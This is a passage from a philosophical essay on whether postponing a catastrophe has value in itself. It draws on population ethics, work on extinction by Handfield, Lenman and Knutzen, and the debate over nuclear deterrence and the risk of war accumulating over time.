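If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settlement, a person-affecting utilitarian also has a reason to want technology sooner, and has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe, a trade-off Bostrom returned to in a 2026 paper. But when a delay holds back nothing useful, it looks much better on the person-affecting view than on the total view. Someone who would lose 40 years of life in a catastrophe today would get back up to ten of them, a quarter of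 the loss, if it came ten years later, and the person-affecting view doesn't compare that gain with the loss of a billion-year future.

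## Are the extra years worth anything in themselves?

A ten-year delay would not look small to the people who lived through it, though it does in Bostrom's argument, which compares it with a future of millions or billions of years. Suppose a catastrophe would soon kill all eight billion people now alive, and a treaty postpones it by ten years without making it any less likely. If it comes anyway, each of them will have had up to ten more years, for a total of up to 80 billion years of life.

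That figure is slightly too high. About 60 million people die of other causes every year, so about 600 million would die before the ten years ended. They would miss about five of those years on average, which lowers the total to 77 billion. If the eventual probability of catastrophe is 20%, the expected gain is about 15 billion years of life, which is the first term in the value of a delay.

### Saving a life only postpones a death

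A surgeon who saves a patient's life postpones the patient's death, but the patient is still certain to die eventually. If postponing a death had value only when it made the death less likely ever to happen, medicine would be worthless except for relieving pain. Anyone who applies this strict standard to existential catastrophe has to explain why postponing eight billion deaths at once is worth nothing when postponing one is worth a great deal.

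If saving a life adds 40 years on average, doctors would have to save about 1.9 billion people to add 77 billion years. The comparison is rough, because ten years each for eight billion people may not be as good as 40 years each for two billion. A ten-year delay might let an 85-year-old live out the rest of their natural life, but a five-year-old would die at fifteen.

The philosopher Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, also starts from the death of individuals. Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us, since we are not there to experience it. Handfield replies that death is bad for people when it deprives them of good things they would otherwise have had, even if they are not there to miss them. A death can deprive someone only if a better alternative was possible. Given the heat death that Greaves mentions, the only alternative to a species' extinction is a later extinction, so any reason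 to avoid extinction must be a reason to prefer it later.

Handfield would not count most of the 77 billion years as a reason of this kind. He imagines the last human alive, whose survival would also prolong the existence of the species, and argues that there would be just as much reason to prolong her life if other people were alive too. Similarly, one could say that the extra years are good for the eight billion people who would live them, whether or not the species lasts longer as a result. That may be right, but the years still count against the strict reading.

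In the economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a purely selfish person adds the yearly risk of their own death to the yearly risk of extinction and doesn't care which comes first. People who care about their descendants do care, because their descendants could outlive them but would not survive an extinction.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. Both depend on what happens to existing people, so a delay that gives them ten more years matters.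 But the trauma might count against the delay if everyone spent those years knowing what was coming.

Humanity could go extinct without anyone dying early. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, contrasts an extinction within the next few months, which would deprive living people of many experiences, with one in which everybody stops having children and humanity dies out over 110 to 120 years. Postponing the second kind of extinction by ten years would not lengthen the life of anyone now alive.

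The value of a delay also depends on when the policy that causes it begins. Suppose a treaty signed today moves a war from 2136 to 2146. Handfield thinks a policy needs only a hundred years or so to change who exists, as in Parfit's nuclear waste case. Almost nobody would then live ten years longer than they otherwise would have, so on a person-affecting view the delay is worth very little. If diplomats instead signed the same treaty in 2135, it would give ten more years to billions of people already alive. It is odd for the value of the same ten years to depend so heavily on the signing date, and this counts against relying on a person-affecting view alone.

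### The people born in the extra years

On the total view it doesn't matter who gets the years. About 130 million babies are born each year, so ten more years would add 1.3 billion people, who would live for five years on average before the catastrophe. That adds 6.5 billion years of life to the 77 billion, so for a short delay of a near catastrophe, the total view and the person-affecting view give almost the same figure. The difference grows with the length of the delay. Over a century, a constant population of eight billion would live 800 billion years, of which people alive today would get about 320 billion if they have 40 years left on average.

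Not everyone will count those 1.3 billion short lives as a benefit, since every one ends before the age of ten. On the total view they are a benefit as long as the years are good. The benefit is easier to accept when the delay is longer. If a plague had been due to kill everyone in 1926 and someone had delayed it until 2026, more than ten billion people would have lived who otherwise would not have. Many of them would have died of old age before the plague arrived. It is hard to believe that such a delay would have achieved nothing.

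Average utilitarians, who care about the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, would probably also favour the ten-year delay. It adds about 84 billion years of life but only 1.3 billion people, or about 64 years for each additional person. Most people in history had far shorter lives than that. If a year of life is about as good now as it used to be, the delay raises the average.

None of this makes the passage of time valuable in itself. Handfield compares two histories of humanity. In one, a population the size of New York's exists for a short period, and in the other, a population the size of Swindon's exists for a much longer one. Both contain the same number of lives, and every life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He also doubts that paintings should last as long as possible even with nobody left to see them.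 He finds it very hard to believe that preserving the contents of the Uffizi Gallery after human extinction would be worth one painful kick in the shins. Any value in the extra years must therefore come from the lives people lead during them.

The total view has its own difficulty here. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, notes that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, for example by being much larger. Yet failing to postpone extinction seems terrible if humanity would lose a utopia as a result, but not if it would lose a dystopia. Someone who finds this persuasive may judge the extra years by more than how much happiness they contain.

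### Somebody has to be last

Lenman's paper is the main source of the claim that the date of extinction does not matter from an impersonal standpoint. As Handfield describes the argument, Lenman compares the prospect of imminent extinction to infertility. A couple lose something they had hoped for when they find that they cannot have children. Similarly, a generation that learns it will be the last finds that many of its projects will come to nothing without successors to carry them on. This is a real misfortune, but every possible history has a last generation. A delay moves the misfortune from one generation to another, so impersonally it makes "no very obvious difference" when extinction happens.

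Lenman also rejects the idea that humanity would be dying young if it ended soon. A person who dies at twelve misses most of a normal human life, but a species has no normal life to complete. Whether the present is humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how much longer humanity lasts. "Childhood" here means only "early", unless history has some goal that it would be tragic to miss.

There are at least two good replies. One, from Handfield, is that in any history, postponing the end would benefit the people who would otherwise have been last. It would not make the new last generation worse off, because without the delay they would never have existed. So although somebody has to be last, there is always a person-affecting reason to delay and none against it.

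The other reply is to count the generations before the last one. Lenman's argument shows that there is one last generation whenever extinction happens, but the histories may still differ in value because the longer one contains more of these earlier generations. On the total view, the additional lives make the longer history better if they are happy. Lenman needs a reason to leave them out, such as the view that creating happy people does not make the world better.

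The argument is also much stronger for long delays than for short ones. After ten years the population would be about 8.7 billion, and roughly 85% of those people would have been alive at the start. A ten-year delay would therefore mostly give the same victims ten more years of life rather than shift the misfortune to other people.

Handfield makes the issue more precise with a simple model. The well-being of generation i, in a history with n generations, is

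w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

People enjoy private goods (p) within their own generation, and they get shared goods (s) from later generations continuing what they started. Suppose each generation has 80 units of private goods, plus 20 units of shared goods if another generation follows. A delay that allows one more generation raises the old last generation's total from 80 to 100 and adds a new last generation with 80. On the total view, which adds up all the units, the world gains 100.

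Suppose life has become so hard that the new generation's private goods come to −30. The generation that would have been last still gains its 20 units, but the total falls by 10. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict, because people have strong reasons of their own to continue the species even though it would be impartially better if they did not. He calls these reasons partial, since they come from each generation's attachment to its own projects. He thinks they are the most powerful reasons to prolong the species, and that they are strongest for the last few generations.

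Handfield thinks such a conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will expand and engulf the Earth, which by then will have been too hot to live on for millions of years. Settlers in other solar systems would eventually face the same problem. He allows that, until then, ten or twenty miserable generations would not settle the matter, since happier ones might follow.

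That last point depends on there being later generations, and with a pure delay there may be none. If people could hold off a plague only by spending thirty miserable years in sealed shelters, and it was then certain to kill them all, nothing afterwards could make up for those years. So the impartial reasons could count against a delay long before the Sun becomes a threat.

### How much future do people need?

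Reasons of partiality can make a long delay almost as good as prevention. Handfield assumes that people's projects need to continue for a substantial but finite time after their deaths. If that time is 200 years and a measure postpones extinction by 300, the projects of everyone alive today can continue for as long as they need to, and preventing extinction altogether would do nothing more for these people. Later generations living closer to the extinction would still have too little time for their own projects.

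The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that many ordinary activities would lose their value for us if we knew that nobody would come after us. Handfield takes some of his remarks to imply that this value requires an endless line of descendants. If it does, neither a delay nor anything else could preserve it. *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of Scheffler's book in Boston Review, assumes that humanity will eventually end and expresses the hope that the end is far enough away for people to flourish in the meantime.

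Trisel doubts that people need posterity this much. He accepts Lenman's claim about the impersonal standpoint but rejects the idea that an early end would empty our lives of meaning. Most people's goals, such as finishing a degree, marrying, having a career or travelling, fit within a lifetime. A writer who wants readers in a thousand years depends on posterity, but Trisel thinks that ambition is unrealistic, and he compares the wish to leave an everlasting trace to trying to jump to the moon.

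This seems right about most goals but wrong about some modest ones. A doctor who starts a thirty-year trial of a dementia treatment needs people to be alive in thirty years, even though she does not want to be immortal. Still, if Trisel is mostly right, a delay is valuable to living people mainly because they live longer, and less because somebody carries on their work.

We may also have obligations to the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that if humanity unanimously chose to end itself, it would wrong the ancestors who made sacrifices for posterity, because those sacrifices would become less worthwhile. Their argument concerns deliberate extinction, but if it works, postponing a catastrophe should also have some value, because more people would benefit from those sacrifices.

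### Unfinished business

In his remark about childhood, Lenman assumes that history has no goal. The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen agrees in *Unfinished Business* (2023) that history has no built-in purpose, but argues that people have given it some goals. He develops a suggestion by Jonathan Bennett, who thought in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished.

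Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value. Some activities have perpetuation-value, meaning it is good for them to continue. His example is art, which has no final goal. Picasso reportedly said, on visiting the Lascaux cave paintings, that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Other activities have progress-value, meaning it is good to complete them or get closer to completing them. His main example is science, whose goal is the systematic understanding of nature, although nobody knows how much of that understanding humans can reach.

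The goal has to be worth reaching for its own sake, and Knutzen thinks it also has to give people a reason to keep humanity going. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but hunger only gives people a reason to feed whoever exists. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to keep humanity going.

Knutzen does not think this value reduces to well-being. He would find it meaningful if somebody worked out a unified theory of all physical forces, even if future discoveries made nobody better off. He would also consider it reasonable to prefer a history in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential over a longer history that has more total well-being but in which humanity never reaches that potential.

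Knutzen does not discuss delays, but his view implies that a delay is valuable to the extent that people get important work done in the extra time, even if that work does nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. Suppose physicists would find the unified theory in 2050, but a catastrophe is certain to kill everyone in 2045. Postponing the catastrophe to 2055 would let them finish the theory. Postponing it by another ten years might add much less value, even though just as many people would live through those years.

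Progress-value also has an upper limit, because a finished project cannot become more finished. Suppose that all of humanity's important business would take a thousand years at a steady pace. A ten-year delay would then be worth a hundredth of everything there is to gain, even if humanity could otherwise last for a billion years. Bostrom's comparison needs a future whose value keeps growing with its length, and this one stops growing. (If the business would take a million years, ten of them would again be negligible.)

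It may seem pointless to finish physics the week before everyone dies. Knutzen considers a related worry, that a scientific achievement that benefits nobody may be as pointless as people all over the world holding up lights to form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, with nobody there to see it. He replies that science is different because people already value it and find meaning in taking part. I think this answers the worry for a discovery that people have some time to understand, but it is less convincing for one that has been written down but not yet understood when the catastrophe arrives.

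Other philosophers doubt the general approach. Handfield does not find it particularly plausible that the height of human achievement matters apart from the people who enjoy it, though he admits he cannot refute the idea. He adds that the idea might support an earlier end, and quotes Thomas Hurka's suggestion that Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last two defeats. If humanity had passed its peak, extra years of decline might spoil its record in the same way. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that if a meaningful history resembles a meaningful life, the resulting reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from Knutzen's. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, criticises views that add some value of humanity's existence to the welfare of future lives, because the two values will conflict and he sees no plausible way to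 resolve this. He prefers to rely on welfare alone, which still makes extra years worth having if they are good.

### If the extra years are bad

All of this assumes that the extra years are good. Schopenhauer thought human life was a burden that a compassionate person would spare the next generation. Trisel answers that if everyone wished they had never been born, there would be many more suicides, and people would not try so hard to live as long as possible. This does not fully answer Schopenhauer, since people may cling to a life that it would have been kinder not to start. It is a better defence of delay, because most of the extra years go to people who are already alive and want to go on living.

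The case is harder to make once animals count. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. At that rate, a ten-year delay would mean killing about 800 billion more, or roughly ten for every year of human life gained. If a chicken's suffering matters even a fraction as much as a person's, it is not obvious that the total is positive. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also concedes that if present conditions for humans, farmed animals and wild animals continued in the long run, it would be unclear whether spreading life to other planets was desirable.

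That essay's reply is that future people will probably care about the same things we find valuable, so conditions need not stay as they are. This is a reasonable hope for the next thousand years, but it gives little reason to value a pure delay, because if the catastrophe comes after ten years, only improvements within those ten years count.

Wild animals make the value of the extra years even less certain. Many catastrophes would kill people but leave other species alive, so delaying one would prolong humans' effect on those species. Trisel cites the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who thought that the rest of life on Earth would probably be better off without humans. If so, extra human years harm it. But if most wild animals go hungry and die young, it may be good that people take up so much of their land, and nobody knows which view is closer to the truth.

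The objection has much less force on a person-affecting view, even one that includes animals. Chickens raised for meat usually live for a few weeks, so nearly all the animals that would suffer during the ten years would never exist if the catastrophe came now. A view that gives no weight to creating happy lives may also give none to creating miserable ones. Handfield calls person-affecting reasons notoriously insensitive to suffering in future generations, and many people will think that a view which leaves out 800 billion animals is mistaken.

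### Who can still hold the strict reading?

A pure delay of a near catastrophe has positive value on person-affecting views, on contractualism, on Handfield's partial reasons, and on the total view if the years are good. It also has value on Knutzen's view if people make progress on something important in the meantime. Anyone who holds that the delay is worth nothing has to reject all of these, including the ordinary reason for saving a life. Lenman, who takes an impersonal standpoint, doesn't go that far, because he accepts that people have good personal reasons to care about their successors.

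Someone could also defend the claim that a delay has value *only* when it lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe by arguing that the added years would be bad. Factory farming might make the present decades bad. As with Parfit's war, a pure delay that adds only bad years makes things worse on the total view, even if later centuries would be good. This position is consistent, but it depends on how people treat animals in the added years. If people gave up factory farming, defenders of the position would have to count those years as a benefit.

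## If nuclear war comes sooner or later, what has deterrence bought?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Its defenders credit it with the peace between the great powers since 1945. Its critics reply that it has only postponed a war that will be far worse when it comes. The two sides have argued for decades, so deterrence is probably the most thoroughly debated case of postponing a catastrophe.

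A nuclear war might not be an existential catastrophe. McMahan wrote in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* that most scientists thought extinction unlikely, though he expected a large nuclear war to leave far fewer people living much worse lives. Much of the debate is therefore about a ruined world with people still in it, which affects who would have grounds to complain about the delay.

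### A low risk that never reaches zero

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was a leading defender of deterrence. He thought leaders may start a conventional war because they hope to win it, but that a leader who provokes a nuclear attack on his own cities is certain to lose. Even a small chance of retaliation should therefore deter him. Waltz concluded that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero".

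In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall (2007) grants this for the sake of argument and asks what happens over several centuries. He argues that war eventually becomes almost certain unless the yearly chance of it keeps falling. He thinks 1% a year is a reasonable guess for the Cold War, with a higher risk during crises. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Even at 1% a year, war becomes more likely than not after 69 years.

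Suppose deterrence cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophic war from 1% to 0.5%. If each yearly chance stays constant, the chance of such a war within a given period is as follows.

| Period | At 1% a year | At 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 26% | 14% |
| 100 years | 63% | 39% |
| 500 years | 99% | 92% |
| 1,000 years | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

If deterrence halves the annual risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%, it greatly reduces the chance of war within a century but only slightly reduces the chance within five centuries. If the risk would stay constant forever at either level, war is eventually certain, and deterrence only delays it, by 100 years on average.

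Rendall agrees with Waltz that the first nuclear war would probably be limited. But he expects that states will go on competing afterwards and that sooner or later, perhaps in the twenty-eighth nuclear war, a fanatical or frightened leader will use hydrogen bombs in large numbers. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, compares the peace since 1945 to a safe flight. Planes land safely mostly because of skill, but no airline can expect to avoid crashes forever.

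### Who gains and who pays

Rendall mainly objects that deterrence exploits future people. Generations before the nuclear war benefit from a lower risk of conventional war, while those after it live with the destruction. Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term he takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on climate change. Fossil fuels are another example, since people enjoy the energy now and leave most of the damage to their descendants.

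The figures in the table do not by themselves support this charge. If deterrence only postpones the same war, it does not lower any generation's chance of living before that war. When the yearly chance of war is 0.5% rather than 1%, people in every future century are more likely to live before it. The gain is largest for people living about 140 years from now, whose chance rises from 25% to 50%. People living 500 years from now gain about seven percentage points.

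The charge depends on a different comparison, in which a world without nuclear weapons has more wars but recovers from them. Rendall notes that wars between great powers have occurred about twice a century in modern times. Suppose that nuclear weapons prevented all such wars but created a 0.5% chance each year of a nuclear war that would leave the world in ruins for thousands of years. For people alive today, the chance of a great-power war within 30 years would fall from 45% to 14%. But people born 300 years from now would have a 78% chance of being born into the ruins. Without nuclear weapons, they would face only a 45% chance of a conventional great-power war over 30 years.

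On these figures, deterrence benefits the present generation on balance only if a nuclear war would be less than about three times as bad for that generation as a conventional one. If a nuclear war would kill most people in the warring countries, deterrence may well be bad on balance even for the people it is supposed to benefit. Rendall's argument therefore requires the risk of nuclear war to be very low in any one lifetime. He says he is arguing against the optimists on their own terms. He thinks relying on deterrence is foolish if they are wrong about how much it reduces the risk of war, and exploitative if they are right.

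Rendall tests deterrence against three theories of what generations owe each other. In the philosopher John Rawls's version of social contract theory, people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Rendall imagines people who do not know whether they will be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700. He thinks they would refuse to rely on thousands of nuclear weapons. Theories of distributive justice give later people a claim to a livable planet and to what earlier people built. Depriving them of these would wrong them, much as a father wrongs his children by selling the family heirlooms to buy champagne. Utilitarians would compare a century or two of benefits from deterrence with the centuries or millennia of suffering that follow.

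A defender of deterrence might answer that each generation takes the same gamble and one of them is unlucky. Rendall accepts that this answer might work if only the generation alive during the war suffered, since that generation at least benefited from deterrence until the war began. But its descendants would also suffer the damage, without ever having benefited.

The charge of exploitation therefore fits poorly with a war that kills everyone, since no later generations would be left to live in the ruins. Rendall notes that average well-being over all of history might even stay fairly high in that case, but says this is hardly a moral argument for extinction. By Parfit's reasoning, extinction would still be much worse than ruin followed by recovery, but not because later generations would be exploited.

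Even the survivors' complaint faces the problem in Parfit's case of buried nuclear waste, because without deterrence other people would have been born in their place. Rendall replies that the same reasoning would excuse squandering the world's resources, a conclusion almost nobody accepts. He adds that life after a nuclear war might be so wretched that the survivors could complain of having been born at all.

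### A risk that accumulates without rising

Franziska Stärk's *False Twins* (2025) compares nuclear deterrence with inaction on climate change. Climate risks build up and worsen from one generation to the next. The longer states keep nuclear weapons, the more likely nuclear war becomes at some point, but the risk in any given year need not rise. Stärk calls nuclear risks transient because the risk created by a decision disappears once the danger has passed without a catastrophe.

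If she is right, the decades since 1945 were a real gain. People survived the risk they ran, and running it has not made the next decade more dangerous. The chance of nuclear war next year depends on the weapons, leaders and quarrels that exist then, unlike the amount of carbon dioxide in the air today, which depends on what earlier generations burned.

The same feature makes it easy to put off a solution. If the risk of war is 0.5% a year, keeping the weapons for another 30 years carries a 14% risk. Each later generation faces the same choice at the same risk, and if ten generations in a row keep the weapons, the combined risk is 78%. Rendall argues that deterrence may be a good bet for each generation in the nuclear states until war breaks out.

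Public opinion is consistent with this. Rendall reports that in two 2018 surveys, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%, yet in mid-2022, even after Russia had invaded Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future.

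### McMahan's comparison

McMahan argued from a different starting point. He wanted to show that a policy of non-nuclear defence would be better for the United States than deterrence as practised in the 1980s, even if the Soviet Union kept its weapons. McMahan reasons roughly as follows:

- A nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination, both for people now alive and for future generations.
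- Deterrence makes Soviet domination unlikely but leaves a significant chance of nuclear war, even within 30 years.
- Giving up nuclear weapons would make nuclear war less likely. It would also make domination more likely, but not by a significantly larger amount.
- A policy is better if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome without raising the chance of a much less bad one by significantly more, provided its other effects do not outweigh this.

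Suppose, with invented figures, that disarmament would cut the 30-year chance of nuclear war by 20 percentage points, from 26% to 6%, but raise the chance of Soviet domination by 25 points, from 5% to 30%. McMahan would probably still choose disarmament, because the two changes are similar in size and nuclear war is much worse than domination.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka disagreed. He held that when nobody can estimate the probabilities or values reliably, it is rational to choose the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster. In this example, the chance of one disaster or the other is 31% under deterrence and 36% under disarmament, assuming the two cannot both happen, so Kavka would keep the weapons. McMahan replies that nobody knows whether deterrence has the lower total risk. Kavka's principle also ignores how much worse one disaster is than the other, which is hard to justify if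 one of them might end humanity.

The weight McMahan gives to nuclear war depends on future generations. One defender of deterrence had argued that people who accept its risks for themselves may also accept them for their descendants, because people who never exist lose nothing. McMahan answers that Soviet domination would not make most future people worse off either, since it would change who was born, as in Parfit's case. Any reason to spare future generations Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, and from an impersonal point of view it matters more that they exist at all.

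McMahan also argues that creating a person with a good life benefits that person. Most people agree that creating someone whose life will be miserable is wrong, and he thinks the best explanation is that it harms the person created. If so, creating someone with a good life can benefit that person, and people have some moral reason to provide benefits.

McMahan sees that the loss of future lives cannot fully explain why extinction is so bad. Failing to settle a second planet might prevent as many future lives as extinction on Earth would, yet extinction seems far worse. He suggests that it is worse because it also ends the development of human culture and takes much of the meaning out of the lives of people already here.

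McMahan's concern for all future generations does not fit easily with his 30-year period. In the example, unilateral disarmament lowers the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.2%. If it stayed at 0.2%, the chance of war within five centuries would be about 63%, compared with 99% under deterrence, and war would eventually be certain under both policies. Disarmament would then also be a delay, though a much longer one. To protect distant generations, it would have to start a process that kept lowering the yearly chance. McMahan gives some reasons to expect this, such as a slower arms race, less fear on both sides and perhaps large Soviet cuts in return.

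### Does the yearly chance stay the same?

Defenders of deterrence can reply that nobody knows the yearly chance of war and there is no reason to think it is constant. Their favourite example of overconfidence is the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who predicted in 1960 that nuclear war would come within ten years. He called this "a mathematical certainty" according to Nye (2023) in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, or a "statistical fact" according to Waltz. Waltz mocked the prediction and remarked that, to critics, fifty-odd years of peace were apparently not long enough to show that deterrence was stable.

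Rendall answers that they were not long enough, since nobody can tell whether the risk over the previous half-century had been 40% or 15%. A simple calculation supports him. For war within ten years to be 99% certain, the yearly chance would have to be about 37%, and the failure of Snow's prediction is good evidence against a figure that high. But the chance of getting through the 80 years after 1945 without such a war was 45% if the yearly risk was 1%, and 92% if it was 0.1%. Avoiding one for that long is about twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is only weak evidence that the risk was the lower one.

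Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the Carter administration, objects to the whole idea of adding up yearly chances as if they were coin flips. Nye compares human decisions to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds of the next. War was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962, and the leaders on both sides had learned from the crisis or been frightened by it. (He also says that a 1% chance of war in forty years becomes 99% after eight thousand years. The correct figure is about 87%, though this makes little difference to his argument.)

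He is right that the yearly chances of war are not independent, but that alone does not prevent war in the long run. If leaders become careful after each crisis and careless again a generation later, the yearly chance fluctuates around some average, and war still comes eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for long-run survival requires the yearly chance to fall towards zero quickly enough.

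Nye quotes a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the chance of war is 1% this year and each year's chance is 80% of the previous year's, the probability that war ever happens is about 5%. If the yearly chance falls more slowly, that probability is higher.

| Yearly fall in the chance of war | Probability of war for all time, starting from 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 18% |
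| 1% | 63% |
| none | 100% |

Rendall considers a 20% yearly fall in the chance of war optimistic even for a liberal, and says realists, who think rivalry between states is permanent, have no reason to expect a steady fall at all. This is a good reply to Garwin's figure, but the table shows that much slower progress would also help. If the chance of war falls by 5% a year, it halves about every fourteen years, and humanity is more likely than not to avoid nuclear war forever.

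It is unclear whether anything like this is happening. By Nye's count, the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from a Cold War peak of about fifty thousand warheads to about thirteen thousand, but fewer warheads do not necessarily make war less likely. Nye lists cyberattacks on command systems, laser attacks on satellites and artificial intelligence in autonomous weapons as new sources of danger. Rendall expects new nuclear states to go through their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis.

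### An earlier war or a smaller one

People can also make a nuclear war less destructive. Rendall thinks states without nuclear weapons should never build them, even at the risk of conquest. He does not ask the existing nuclear powers to disarm completely, because in a crisis they might race to rearm and one might attack before the other was ready. He proposes that Russia and the United States keep about 200 warheads each, which should be enough to deter an attack if Waltz is right that leaders will not risk losing even a few cities.

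Rendall would accept these cuts even if they made war more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the present arsenals give a 0.5% yearly chance of war and that one war in five would be an existential catastrophe. Small arsenals might double the yearly chance of war to 1% but reduce the share of wars that would be existential to one in a hundred. Over two centuries, the chance of at least one nuclear war would rise from 63% to 87%, while the chance of an existential catastrophe would fall from 18% to 2%.

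This is the reverse of what Rendall thinks deterrence does now. War comes sooner, and more of the harm falls on the people who chose the policy. That is hard on anyone likely to die in the earlier war, and 200 warheads on each side could still kill more people than both world wars. But someone who wants to lower the eventual probability of existential catastrophe should prefer this policy if the figures are even roughly right.

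McMahan also recommends a small arsenal, at least for an interim period. He thinks such a cut by the United States would be a useful test of how the Soviet Union might react to complete disarmament.

### Acceptance on conditions

Many people who accepted deterrence meant to accept it only for a time. The best-known example is the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States, which judged in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) that deterrence may be morally acceptable on three conditions: its only purpose must be to stop others from using nuclear weapons, it must aim for a sufficient arsenal rather than a superior one, and states must use it as "a step on the way toward progressive disarmament". The bishops restated these conditions ten years later in *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace*.

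The last condition is an early case of judging a delay by how people use it. The bishops had been even more explicit in an earlier statement, quoted in Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*. They tolerated the possession of nuclear weapons as the lesser of two evils while negotiations to phase out deterrence went forward, but said that if hope for the negotiations disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession outright.

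By 1993 the Cold War was over, and Catholics disagreed about whether states had met the condition. The bishops reported that some pointed to the large cuts in nuclear arsenals, and others to the nuclear powers' apparent unwillingness to eliminate the weapons. Both groups were right about the facts. The condition required progress but set no deadline for complete disarmament, so people could describe the same ten years as progress toward disarmament or as a failure to achieve it.

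Nye also accepts deterrence conditionally. States must use it only for self-defence, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, and limit harm to innocent people. They must also lower the risk of war in the near term and try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time. He thinks the present generation owes future ones roughly equal access to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk. He considers abolition a worthy aim, but not a realistic one in the near term.

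Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks that states cannot meet these conditions. In *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence*, she points out that a threat deters only if others believe it. States therefore plan, build and rehearse for nuclear war as they do for any other kind. Officials reject deep cuts, or a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because such steps would make the threat less believable. If she is right, deterrence gains time but also prevents people from using that time to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons.

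The history does not entirely support her view, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts while both still relied on deterrence. But those cuts followed a political change in Moscow that few people had expected. The political scientist Kenneth Oye holds that the long nuclear standoff helped bring about Soviet liberalisation. If so, part of the delay was productive, because the extra time helped end the rivalry that had made war likely.

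Rendall takes seriously the possibility that large arsenals will keep the peace long enough for democracy and trade to make war obsolete, in which case premature cuts might interrupt the process. But he says governments that defend their arsenals this way ought to be working much harder for peace. In fiscal year 2000, the United States spent only $16 million on direct democracy assistance for Russia.

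By 2022 Rendall was himself recommending policies that gain time. He wants a peace that lasts until nuclear weapons become obsolete or people can spread safely to other planets, and he thinks most proposed international reforms would not last long enough. One Russian scholar, for example, favours an agreement among the great powers like the Concert of Europe, which kept the peace after Napoleon but broke down about 40 years later with the Crimean War. A new concert that lasted as long would be a pure delay if the danger then returned unchanged.

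## When does waiting lower the eventual probability?

A new concert of great powers would lower the eventual probability of nuclear war only if something made war less likely while the concert lasted. What waiting can achieve also depends on the kind of danger. People run a state risk for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having thousands of nuclear weapons ready to fire. They run a step risk once, in passing from one condition to another, for example when they first use a powerful technology. The distinction seems to come from Bostrom, and Ord calls a step risk a transition risk.

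State risk adds up for as long as people stay in a dangerous condition. At 0.1% a year, ten years carry about a 1% chance of catastrophe, and fifty years about 5%. Waiting raises the total risk until people leave the condition or make it safer. A step risk does not grow with time. If a new technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone when engineers first switch it on, waiting ten years leaves that chance at 10% unless somebody makes the technology safer in the meantime.

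Suppose that safety work during a ten-year delay would cut that chance from 10% to 8%. The delay would lower the overall risk, but by less than 2 percentage points, because state risks from other sources would continue. At 0.1% a year, they would offset about half of the gain.

### If progress brings the end

People can delay a single technology or progress in general. Ord considers the general case in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, institutions and morals one year ahead of where they would have been. If life gets better every year, people at any later date are better off, which is the usual economic argument for progress. But each year's benefit comes from reaching the following year's conditions early. Ord compares the argument to a Ponzi scheme that never has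 to pay out, because economists assume that the future is infinite.

If the future is finite, the result depends on what determines when it ends. For example, a future might last five years, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn because life keeps improving. Ord discusses only advances, but the last row of the table applies his reasoning to a halt.

| | The end comes at a fixed date | Progress brings the end |
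|---|---|---|
| No change | 1+2+3+4+5 = 15 | 1+2+3+4+5 = 15 |
| All progress one year ahead | 2+3+4+5+6 = 20 | 2+3+4+5 = 14 |
| All progress halted for a year | 1+1+2+3+4 = 11 | 1+1+2+3+4+5 = 16 |

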